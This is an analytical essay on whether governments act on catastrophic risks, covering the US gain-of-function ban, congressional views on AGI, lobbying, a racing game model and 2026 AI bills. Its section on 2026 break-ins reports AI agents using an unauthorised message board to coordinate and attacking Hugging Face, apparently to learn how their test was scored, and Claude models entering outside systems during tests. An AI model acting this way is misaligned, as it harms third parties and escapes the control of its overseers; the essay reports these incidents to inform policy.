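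Officials missed their deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the new rules, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The White House approved the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and published it eight days later. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of the research.

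The policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment on any pathogen, whereas earlier rules covered a limited list of pathogens. Researchers may not use federal money to help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system, or to revive an extinct one such as the 1918 influenza virus. Those who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for five years, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on scientists' reactions.

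The ban has large gaps. It applies only to federally supported research, and the government would need a new law from Congress to control privately funded work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that scientists may still design dangerous organisms on a computer unless the project involves a foreign country or institution of concern. Borderline experiments can also go ahead if an independent review body decides they fall outside the definition.

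Much therefore depends on that body and the detailed rules. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave the government 90 days to set up the body and 120 days to write the rules. Both deadlines had passed by late November 2026, and it is unclear whether officials met either. Every project NIH has flagged stays on hold until NIH has its own rules in place.

Some of those projects were probably never very dangerous. Huxiu reports that about half of the 40 paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the wording is so uncertain that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy will discourage infectious disease research in general.

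### Whether the ban counts against Soares

Soares can no longer say that the pandemic led to approximately nothing, because the largest funder of the research has officially banned it, even though scientists never agreed that the research caused COVID-19. The ban took six years, which also fits the reader's estimate of how long a major reform takes. This suggests that Soares judged the result too early.

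But the reform did not come about as his critics had hoped. Years of debate among experts produced the 2024 policy, and the day before it was due to take effect, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The New Atlantis describes how the origin of COVID-19 became a partisan question and the virologists who had defended the research lost their influence. Jay Bhattacharya, one of the advisers who wanted a crackdown, became director of NIH after Trump won the 2024 election. Wei Dai had predicted in 2020 that AI risk would become politicised too, and feared that dangerous AI systems would find human allies who would block a response. Party politics helped to produce a restriction on gain-of-function research but also left it easy to undo, because a later president can replace the 2026 policy as easily as Trump replaced the one before it.

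The ban also falls well short of the coordination between countries that Soares asked for. One government has stopped funding a small field of research that earned almost nobody any money. Companies are still not required to screen orders for synthetic DNA, although that measure has wider support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in asking Congress to require it.

In the calculation above, a clear pass on the pandemic test would have raised the chance of passing the AI test to about 44 percent. A late and partial ban is much weaker evidence. It should raise the estimate only to the extent that capable governments are more likely than others to produce one. This ban came through an election, missed its deadline and may restrict the wrong research, so either kind of government could easily have produced it. On these numbers, it is reasonable to undo most of the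 fall from 27.5 to 19 percent, but not to go any higher.

The method would also be hard to repeat with AI. The US government could stop these experiments by refusing to fund them, because universities depend on its grants. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a government that wants to stop them has to ban work that others are eager to fund.

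## Whether leaders who understand the danger act on it

American officials restricted gain-of-function research without ever agreeing that it had caused the pandemic, so a government doesn't always need to believe in a danger before it acts. Belief may not be enough either, because leaders can understand the danger of AI and still have reasons to do something else. Briefings and better evidence should help if leaders fail to act out of ignorance, but otherwise somebody has to change what they gain or lose by acting.

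### How many have heard the warning

The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, mostly blames ignorance for leaders' inaction. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. His organisation exists to hold such conversations, and he tells readers to discount his argument for that reason.

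He describes four levels that policymakers have to move through. At Level 0 they know that serious people think there is a big problem. At Level 1 they are convinced, at Level 2 they push for safety, and at Level 3 they push for it even when doing so hurts them. He guesses that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums have not reached Level 0. National legislators are further along. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress (about 7 percent), split roughly evenly between the parties, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. He counts only about three at Level 3.

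He also says that the number of worried members of Congress has doubled roughly every five and a half months since early 2023, when it was a handful. That rate doesn't fit the counts, because starting from even one member, it would have produced about 150 by mid-2026. Growth from five to 40 over that period is three doublings, or about one every fourteen months. The faster rate may describe recent growth, but it is a poor basis for predicting when most of Congress will be worried.

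One reader proposed an eight-level ladder that separates private concern from public concern, and a single helpful step from regular effort. The head of CeSIA agreed that it was better. The ladder also shows why counting public statements reveals little, since a politician may be worried but keep quiet, or may voice concern and do nothing more.

His other main evidence is a word search of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. The string "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, but only 32 mentioned biological risk, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned "takeover". A reader objected that people can discuss losing control of AI without using those words. The reader used an AI model to check every submission and found that 108, or 7 percent, raised loss of control or something similar, including those from the African Union and South Korea's AI Safety Institute.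 The CeSIA head replied that only about nine discussed human extinction or disempowerment. The word search therefore missed many submissions that raised loss of control, though most submissions did leave it out.

The submissions came largely from organisations that want to influence governments, so they are better evidence of what leaders hear than of what leaders think. Some organisations deliberately say less than they believe. The head of CeSIA describes a joint submission by about ten groups, most of which had publicly called for "red lines" on AI. The submission named no specific risk because the groups feared that officials would stop reading.

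Talking to politicians sometimes works. In Canada, one campaigner from the advocacy group ControlAI persuaded members of Parliament from several parties to sign a statement about superintelligence, which led to hearings. But another example in the essay undermines the idea that ignorance is the main obstacle. The essay criticizes the lack of compulsory screening of DNA orders, which is fairly inexpensive and was mentioned in the US government's AI plan. Officials don't need to understand superintelligence to see the danger of a company mailing smallpox genes to a stranger.

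Some leaders have heard the warning but don't believe it. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst whom the essay cites, says many people in global policy circles dismiss talk of AGI as a tool of American imperialism. Another briefing from an American laboratory would probably make them more suspicious. The head of CeSIA met a similar reaction after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Ministers' advisers became more interested in cyberattacks, but they also asked whether the company was exaggerating, and few went on to consider loss of control.

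### What members of Congress say

In *What Washington Says About AGI*, LessWrong user zroe1 (2026) tried to measure what members of Congress believe about AGI. An AI model searched the web for every member's public statements, and a second model scored how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much they saw AI as a contest with China. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members, and only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously.

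*What Washington Says About AGI* names 21 members of Congress, seven of whom were worried mainly about losing to China. Representative Nancy Mace said that if America falls behind in the race, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". These members understand that AI could become enormously powerful, and this makes them want to develop it faster. A campaign that convinces politicians of AI's power without convincing them that its makers may lose control of it could therefore increase the danger.

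The scores are noisy, as zroe1 acknowledges, and they measure what members say. A reader who works in politics warned that some of the politicians who explain an issue best are the most beholden to special interests. Bills are complicated and always have flaws, so a member can express concern about a problem and still find a reason to vote against every bill that addresses it.

Yudkowsky and Soares collected statements by worried politicians to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, they write that the main obstacle to recognising the threat is a lack of understanding. The statements prove that American politicians can discuss superintelligence in public without ending their careers. But Yudkowsky and Soares were looking for worried politicians, so the collection is weak evidence of how common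 such worry is.

Their editing also makes one statement look stronger than it was. The collection quotes a politician calling artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* has a fuller version, from a House hearing in June 2025, in which Representative Jill Tokuda was summarising what she said a witness's testimony had made clear. She may well have agreed with him, since she went on to ask what would happen if a country lost control of its AI.

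Dusty Johnson, another member at that hearing, said anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention. Congress was then considering a ten-year block on most state regulation of AI, though the Senate later rejected it overwhelmingly.

By mid-2026 the parties had moved apart on AI in general. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their statements and bills. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. When she asked members to check her labels, anxious Democratic press officers called to say that "critical" was too simple, and she moved a dozen Democrats out of that category.

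One of them was Dave Min, who had warned at a House roundtable in April that without proactive thinking about AI, "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". He then sent Mathur a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". A politician can sincerely hold both views, but the calls suggest that these Democrats thought a reputation for opposing AI could do them some political harm, even as public hostility to it grew.

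Other members at the same roundtable sounded more alarmed. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), the Republican Eli Crane asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", but another Republican, Eric Burlison, asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI companies. Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat there, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place, and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire". Frost understood the danger and still predicted that Congress would fail to act on it.

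### Why the warning is hard to act on

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks people who warn about AI should have more sympathy for the officials they are trying to persuade. *Difficulties of Eschatological policy making* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes his description of a senior policymaker's day. Over breakfast the policymaker worries about a war in Europe and rising prices. Classified briefings describe seventeen groups planning attacks on the public. Then an earnest young person with a PhD announces that something like a god will arrive in two years, and that everyone will die unless the policymaker deals with it now.

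Even if the policymaker believes this and does everything the experts recommend, most people will never know there was a catastrophe to avert, and many of those who do will doubt it was coming. When the policymaker asks the experts how well the measures worked, they answer that these were the minimum and that the danger has grown in the meantime. Clark compares AI development to Russian roulette with an unknown number of bullets, and in that comparison all the policymaker's effort has only made the fatal shot somewhat less likely.

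Clark's company is one of those developing AI, so he has an interest in excusing slow regulation. But his description still explains why a sincere official might turn to another problem, such as inflation, where they can at least see whether prices fall.

Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a computer science degree, has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Yet in Politico's 2024 report *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, he said that being scared of frontier models was not enough for legislation, and that he wanted to know which threat or harm a law would stop. That is a reasonable question, but legislators may not get the most specific answer about loss of control until a system causes it.

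One of Noosphere89's readers was more hopeful, because staying at home to avoid COVID-19 went from a crazy idea to the consensus in about two weeks. Noosphere89 expects job losses to cause a similar change for AI. If so, politicians may first act on AI to protect employment, and the result will depend on whether anyone has given them a measure that also makes AI safer.

### What voters reward

Elected officials also have to consider what wins votes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), economist Andrew Healy and political scientist Neil Malhotra studied whether Americans reward governments for preventing disasters or for helping afterwards. For almost every county in the United States, they combined records of disaster damage and federal spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They estimated how spending in a county changed its vote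 for the president's party by comparing each county with itself over time and allowing for national swings.

When the government raised disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, gained no detectable votes.

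But preparedness was a far better use of the money. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of nearly sixteen to one. The $15 estimate is an average over past projects. The government may have chosen the best ones first, so the next dollar would probably save less, though it would have to save far less to justify that ratio.

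Voters seem to reward money they personally receive. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only relief payments to individuals, such as compensation for a farmer's lost crops, and ignored relief that went to communities, such as money for clearing debris. Voters also ignored preparedness, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. The study found little support for the usual explanations, that voters are impatient or that a later president gets the credit.

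This is discouraging for AI policy, because a law that reduces the risk of losing control of AI gives voters no direct payment. The study is a limited guide because it covers one country and familiar local disasters. Officials also fear blame, which helped drive the excessive spending on Y2K. But Y2K had a known date, whereas a president who prevents an AI catastrophe may never be able to prove that one was coming.

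The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues that politics is especially bad at handling catastrophes that are very rare. He calls the problem the "tragedy of the uncommons", after the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource such as a fishery because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn from experience to protect a fishery, which they can't do with a catastrophe that happens only once.

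*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) gives three reasons why people neglect the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and an unprecedented catastrophe has none. They also become numb to very large numbers of deaths, so a billion victims may move them less than one child would. Finally, the threat of punishment deters people too little, because a large enough catastrophe could leave nobody able to sue or prosecute those responsible.

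The public is often more worried than experts about familiar dangers, but Wiener expects the reverse for rare catastrophes. Opinion polls on AI only partly fit this pattern. In June 2025, 43 percent of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI causing human extinction. But when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem that year, only about 1 percent named AI. Many voters will agree that AI is dangerous if a pollster asks but vote on other issues, so politicians lose little by ignoring the danger.

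Wiener thinks the best argument for acting early is that people can't learn from such a catastrophe afterwards. Uncertainty alone is a weaker argument, since governments face uncertainty about almost everything. He also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another, so his argument supports careful analysis as well as speed.

### What companies spend

Politicians have little electoral reason to restrict AI, and companies give them reasons not to. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That included a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. The annual total is about 0.03 percent of current investment in AI data centres, so delaying a costly rule even briefly could save companies many times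 what they spent on lobbying.

Spending continued to rise in 2026. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counts $20 million from eleven technology companies and their trade associations between January and March. Fortune (2026) reported that six of the largest AI and technology companies employed 307 lobbyists in those months, more than one for every two members of Congress. By comparison, the head of CeSIA cites a 2025 estimate of about 56 full-time AI safety advocates in the United States.

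OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter, a record for them, and Anthropic alone spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company. Companies lobby about many things besides safety, and they don't all want the same laws, so these totals don't show how much they spent opposing safety rules.

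Companies and their owners also fund election campaigns. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't reveal their donors. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. Seeing a campaign against a colleague may be enough to deter a legislator who is worried about AI from pushing for such rules.

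Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. The head of CeSIA quotes these figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

It is harder to show that the industry's lobbying and campaigning change decisions. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links a rise in lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026 to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of more regulation. Companies may therefore spend most when they are losing the argument. Open attacks can also backfire. One of the CeSIA head's readers thinks the industry's campaign against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had passed an AI safety law, helped him present himself as an opponent of "tech oligarchs". Bores still lost his race for Congress, though by less than people had expected,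 according to the reader.

Lobbying also makes it harder to tell leaders who don't understand the danger from leaders who have reasons not to act, because lobbyists can change what leaders believe. Politico reported in 2024 that after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Representative Jay Obernolte said more of his colleagues were openly questioning whether advanced AI was so dangerous. The industry may have given them good arguments. But a legislator whose donations depend on which side they believe is poorly placed to judge, as regulators were when banks were profiting from derivatives before 2008.

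### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai's *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* suggests that even leaders who respond sensibly to the dangers they know about could make a fatal mistake. It assumes that leaders will delay deploying AI only until researchers have solved the legible problems, meaning those leaders can see, so they may deploy it while hidden problems remain. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may be useless or even harmful, because it brings dangerous deployment forward.

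For example, suppose researchers need three years to solve the problems that leaders can see and six years to solve the hidden ones. Leaders deploy the system after three years, which is three years too soon. If extra researchers help solve the visible problems in two years, leaders deploy after two, four years too soon. If those researchers instead make the hidden problems clear to leaders, leaders wait the full six years. That is why Wei Dai thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

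The reader who doubted that leaders would halt for visible problems pointed to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. If the leaders in the hypothetical example would deploy after one year regardless of the problems they could see, working faster on the visible problems would do no harm, and explaining the hidden ones would gain no time.

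The Grok case is moderately strong evidence, because officials may have thought the incident was embarrassing but not dangerous. Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview is counterevidence, since the company held back a valuable product because of a danger anyone could understand. Leaders probably stop for some visible problems and not others, depending on how serious the harm looks and how much they would lose by waiting. If so, Wei Dai's warning is partly right, and how far it holds depends on profits and rivals as well as on what leaders can see.

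Wei Dai also mentions a reply, in the spirit of Christiano's work, that researchers may have to solve visible problems before they can make progress on hidden ones. The reader who cited Grok also feared that the distinction would send scarce researchers towards obscure problems that others had neglected for good reason. Neither reply answers Wei Dai's point in the discussion that leaders may not realise there could be serious problems nobody has shown them. A leader who did realise this would have a reason for caution even when every known test found nothing wrong.

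### Two states that both see the danger

Leaders who fully understand the danger may still race if they don't trust their rivals. Suppose each of two states can develop AI slowly or fast. If both go slowly, each gains 3. If only one goes fast, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. If both go fast, each gains 2. Both states go fast in this prisoner's dilemma, which Miller described in 2013.

Miller's story included some extra danger from racing. To see how much that danger matters, suppose that if either state goes fast, a disaster happens with probability *p* and lowers each state's result by 10. The table gives one state's average result, depending on what it and its rival do.

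| | The rival goes slowly | The rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 3 | 1 − 10*p* |
| Go fast | 4 − 10*p* | 2 − 10*p* |

If the rival goes slowly, a leader does better by also going slowly when 3 > 4 − 10*p*, which means *p* is above 0.1. A leader who puts the risk at 5 percent will therefore race against a cautious rival, while one who puts it at 20 percent will go slowly too. This supports Salamon's reply to Miller that nobody profits from a catastrophe, but only if leaders believe the risk is large enough.

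If the rival goes fast, however, going fast is better whatever the value of *p*, because 2 − 10*p* is more than 1 − 10*p*. The slower state faces the same danger and gets less of the prize. Once the risk is above 10 percent, there are therefore two stable outcomes: both states go slowly, or both go fast. In either case, neither gains by changing course alone, so two leaders who believe in the danger may still both go fast.

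The remaining obstacle is trust. If *q* is the probability that the rival will go slowly, going slowly is the better choice when *p* times *q* is more than 0.1. A leader who sees a 20 percent risk of disaster should therefore go slowly only if the chance that the rival will do the same is more than 50 percent. If the leader sees a 50 percent risk, that chance only has to be more than 20 percent. The rival makes the same calculation, so each leader also has to convince the other that they will go slowly. If one government thinks the risk is only 5 percent, it will race whatever it expects the other to do, and the other then has no reason to go slowly.

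Fear of losing makes restraint harder. Suppose a leader agrees with Mace that falling behind would be terrible, and values it at −5 instead of 1 before counting the risk of disaster. If that risk is 20 percent, the leader would need to be at least 88 percent sure that the rival would go slowly before doing the same, up from 50 percent. Politicians who learn about the dangers of both a rival's superintelligence and an uncontrolled one may therefore be no more willing to slow down than before.

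The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the probability of disaster by more than 10 percentage points, a state would do better to go slowly even while its rival raced. Competition could add that much danger if it led both sides to cut their safety work. Otherwise, even a leader who was certain that racing would end in disaster would need at least a 10 percent chance that the other side would hold back to choose going slowly. Inspections could give the leader that confidence, as satellites and seismographs eventually did for nuclear tests, but another warning about the danger could not.

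## What governments did about AI in 2026, and the time available

Before 2026, anyone predicting how governments would respond to an AI warning shot had to reason from how they had responded to other dangers. In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the computers of real organisations. What governments did next is direct evidence of whether leaders notice the danger, believe in it and act on it. It doesn't yet show whether they act well enough in time, because nobody knows how much time there is.

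### The break-ins

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

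An OpenAI agent had already breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

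People could still stop these systems, so this was loss of control only on a small scale. But the incidents matter for the political argument because they looked like hacking. Ministers who would struggle with a theory of AI goals can understand that a company's software attacked somebody without the company's permission, though those who would rather not worry can blame the misconfiguration.

Warnings from inside the industry followed. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote that people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that several current employees publicly agreed.

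### The first proposals

The US government had started to act on AI before the break-in at Hugging Face. At the beginning of June, President Trump signed an order that asked companies, but did not require them, to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before releasing it. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a reversal for an administration that had mostly left the companies alone.

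Days later Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill in the House. According to *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (Axios, 2026), large developers would have to write and follow safety plans and report serious incidents, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would get $100 million a year for three years, though its standards would be voluntary. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, and that one safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

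On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a successor to the draft, with independent audits and stricter duties for larger developers. It had five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The same day, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled a bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into powerful models. Under that bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

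In 2024 Lieu wanted to know which harm a law would stop, and the July break-in gave him an example. Members had probably begun drafting both bills before the break-in, so it may have drawn attention to the bills more than it changed members' minds.

### Alarm in September

Coxon's warning had a much larger effect on what members of Congress said. Within three days dozens of them, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee. Senator Adam Schiff asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". He wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years but wasn't sure all his colleagues had.

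Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and assess the risk of accidents, including loss of control. They now demanded a vote, writing that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about what such agents could do to computer networks. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, points out that the two parties cooperate most often in crises. After the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns.

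The people who control the agenda were not persuaded. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated, that the companies could "self-police", and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Trump called the danger a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican leader, was working on a lighter bill but did not know if it would advance. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that week. The House had four working days left before a six-week break for the elections.

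Some Democrats were unmoved too. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually lost credibility. The member liked the idea of a special committee because it would save their own staff from learning about AI.

The companies were asking for regulation but disagreed about what kind. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of Thune's talks, which Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would let the industry police itself. A month later Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous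 model off the market. So a legislator who wanted to follow the industry's advice would have had to choose between companies, and none of the options was especially strict.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord with Trump. They agreed to control and monitor their frontier models, to have an internal team and then an outside auditor check those controls, and to have independent board members oversee the results. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord created no new legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

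Two weeks earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups had told the Senate that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. Their letter (ARI, 2026), whose signatories range from Consumer Reports to the Future of Life Institute, asked for standards that the government writes and can enforce. The accord instead closely resembles the voluntary commitments of July 2023, so the federal government was still relying on the same kind of measure after three years and several break-ins.

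The new version does have dates. Trump set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and in early December it agreed a timetable with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to have an internal monitoring team, an outside auditor and a published plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

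Dates make the promise easier to check, since anyone can ask a company in January for its auditor's name. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, so a company could release several models before the first audit is complete. Even a completed audit may not catch much. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

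### A lawsuit and an election

California made the first serious attempt to hold a company responsible. It sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit concerns harm already done, and a court may take years to decide it. But if California wins, every developer will have a financial reason to contain its agents, whether or not Congress passes a law.

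FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes state laws that already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026. These laws are binding and came before any catastrophe, so they count as preventive action, though they mostly require companies to write down and disclose their own precautions.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and will take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favoured safety rules did well, which makes legislators less likely to keep quiet for fear of the industry's money. Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still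 need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

Members soon began preparing for the new Congress. Moran joined two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, to found the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first congressional group devoted to the risks of advanced AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin wanted a joint committee of both houses modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Very few Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, however, which makes that figure less impressive than it looks.

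Thomas Massie, a Republican who was leaving the House, wrote that technology executives fund politicians and then write the laws they have to follow, and that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it".

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposed giving a commission six months to work out what the government should do. One of Baird's precedents is the commission that reviewed American intelligence after the Cold War and told the agencies to pay more attention to terrorism. It did so years before most Americans understood the threat, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 still happened. A commission can help leaders notice a danger and believe in it, but they can still fail to act.

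### The three bills of December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had before it by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
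| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Approving or refusing each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Setting binding standards, blocking release and limiting how fast capabilities grow |

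The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release, which matters because the July agents did their damage before they were sold. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit the growth of a model's capabilities and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, which some people expect to lead to a loss of control. The sponsors' outline also includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

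The proposals had changed a great deal by December. The leading draft in June offered voluntary standards and would have suspended state laws. All three December bills would leave stronger state laws in place, and two would let the government decide which models are safe enough to release. Schiff introduced a licensing bill twelve weeks after asking if Congress was asleep.

Republican support lagged. Obernolte had led the original FRONTIER Act but had not formally joined the revised one, and the SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, more than Democrats have.

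| Stage | What had reached it by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Said | Insiders' warnings, calls for action from dozens of members of Congress, and the companies' promises in the White House accord |
| Proposed | The kill-switch bill, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts |
| Enacted | State laws on frontier AI, and the European Union's AI Act |
| Enforced | Very little. California's suit against OpenAI is the clearest attempt, and no court has decided it |

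### Other governments

Australia was a direct victim of the Medicare breach. Its prime minister called the effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules. A country can punish a foreign developer or keep its products out, but it has little say over how the developer trains and tests its models. Australia also depended on OpenAI to tell it about the breach, and OpenAI took about three months to do so.

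Unlike the American proposals, the European Union's AI Act is already law. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice that companies can use to show they comply lists loss of control among those risks. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had that power for only four months, too short a time to show how it will use it. The reporting rules may not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

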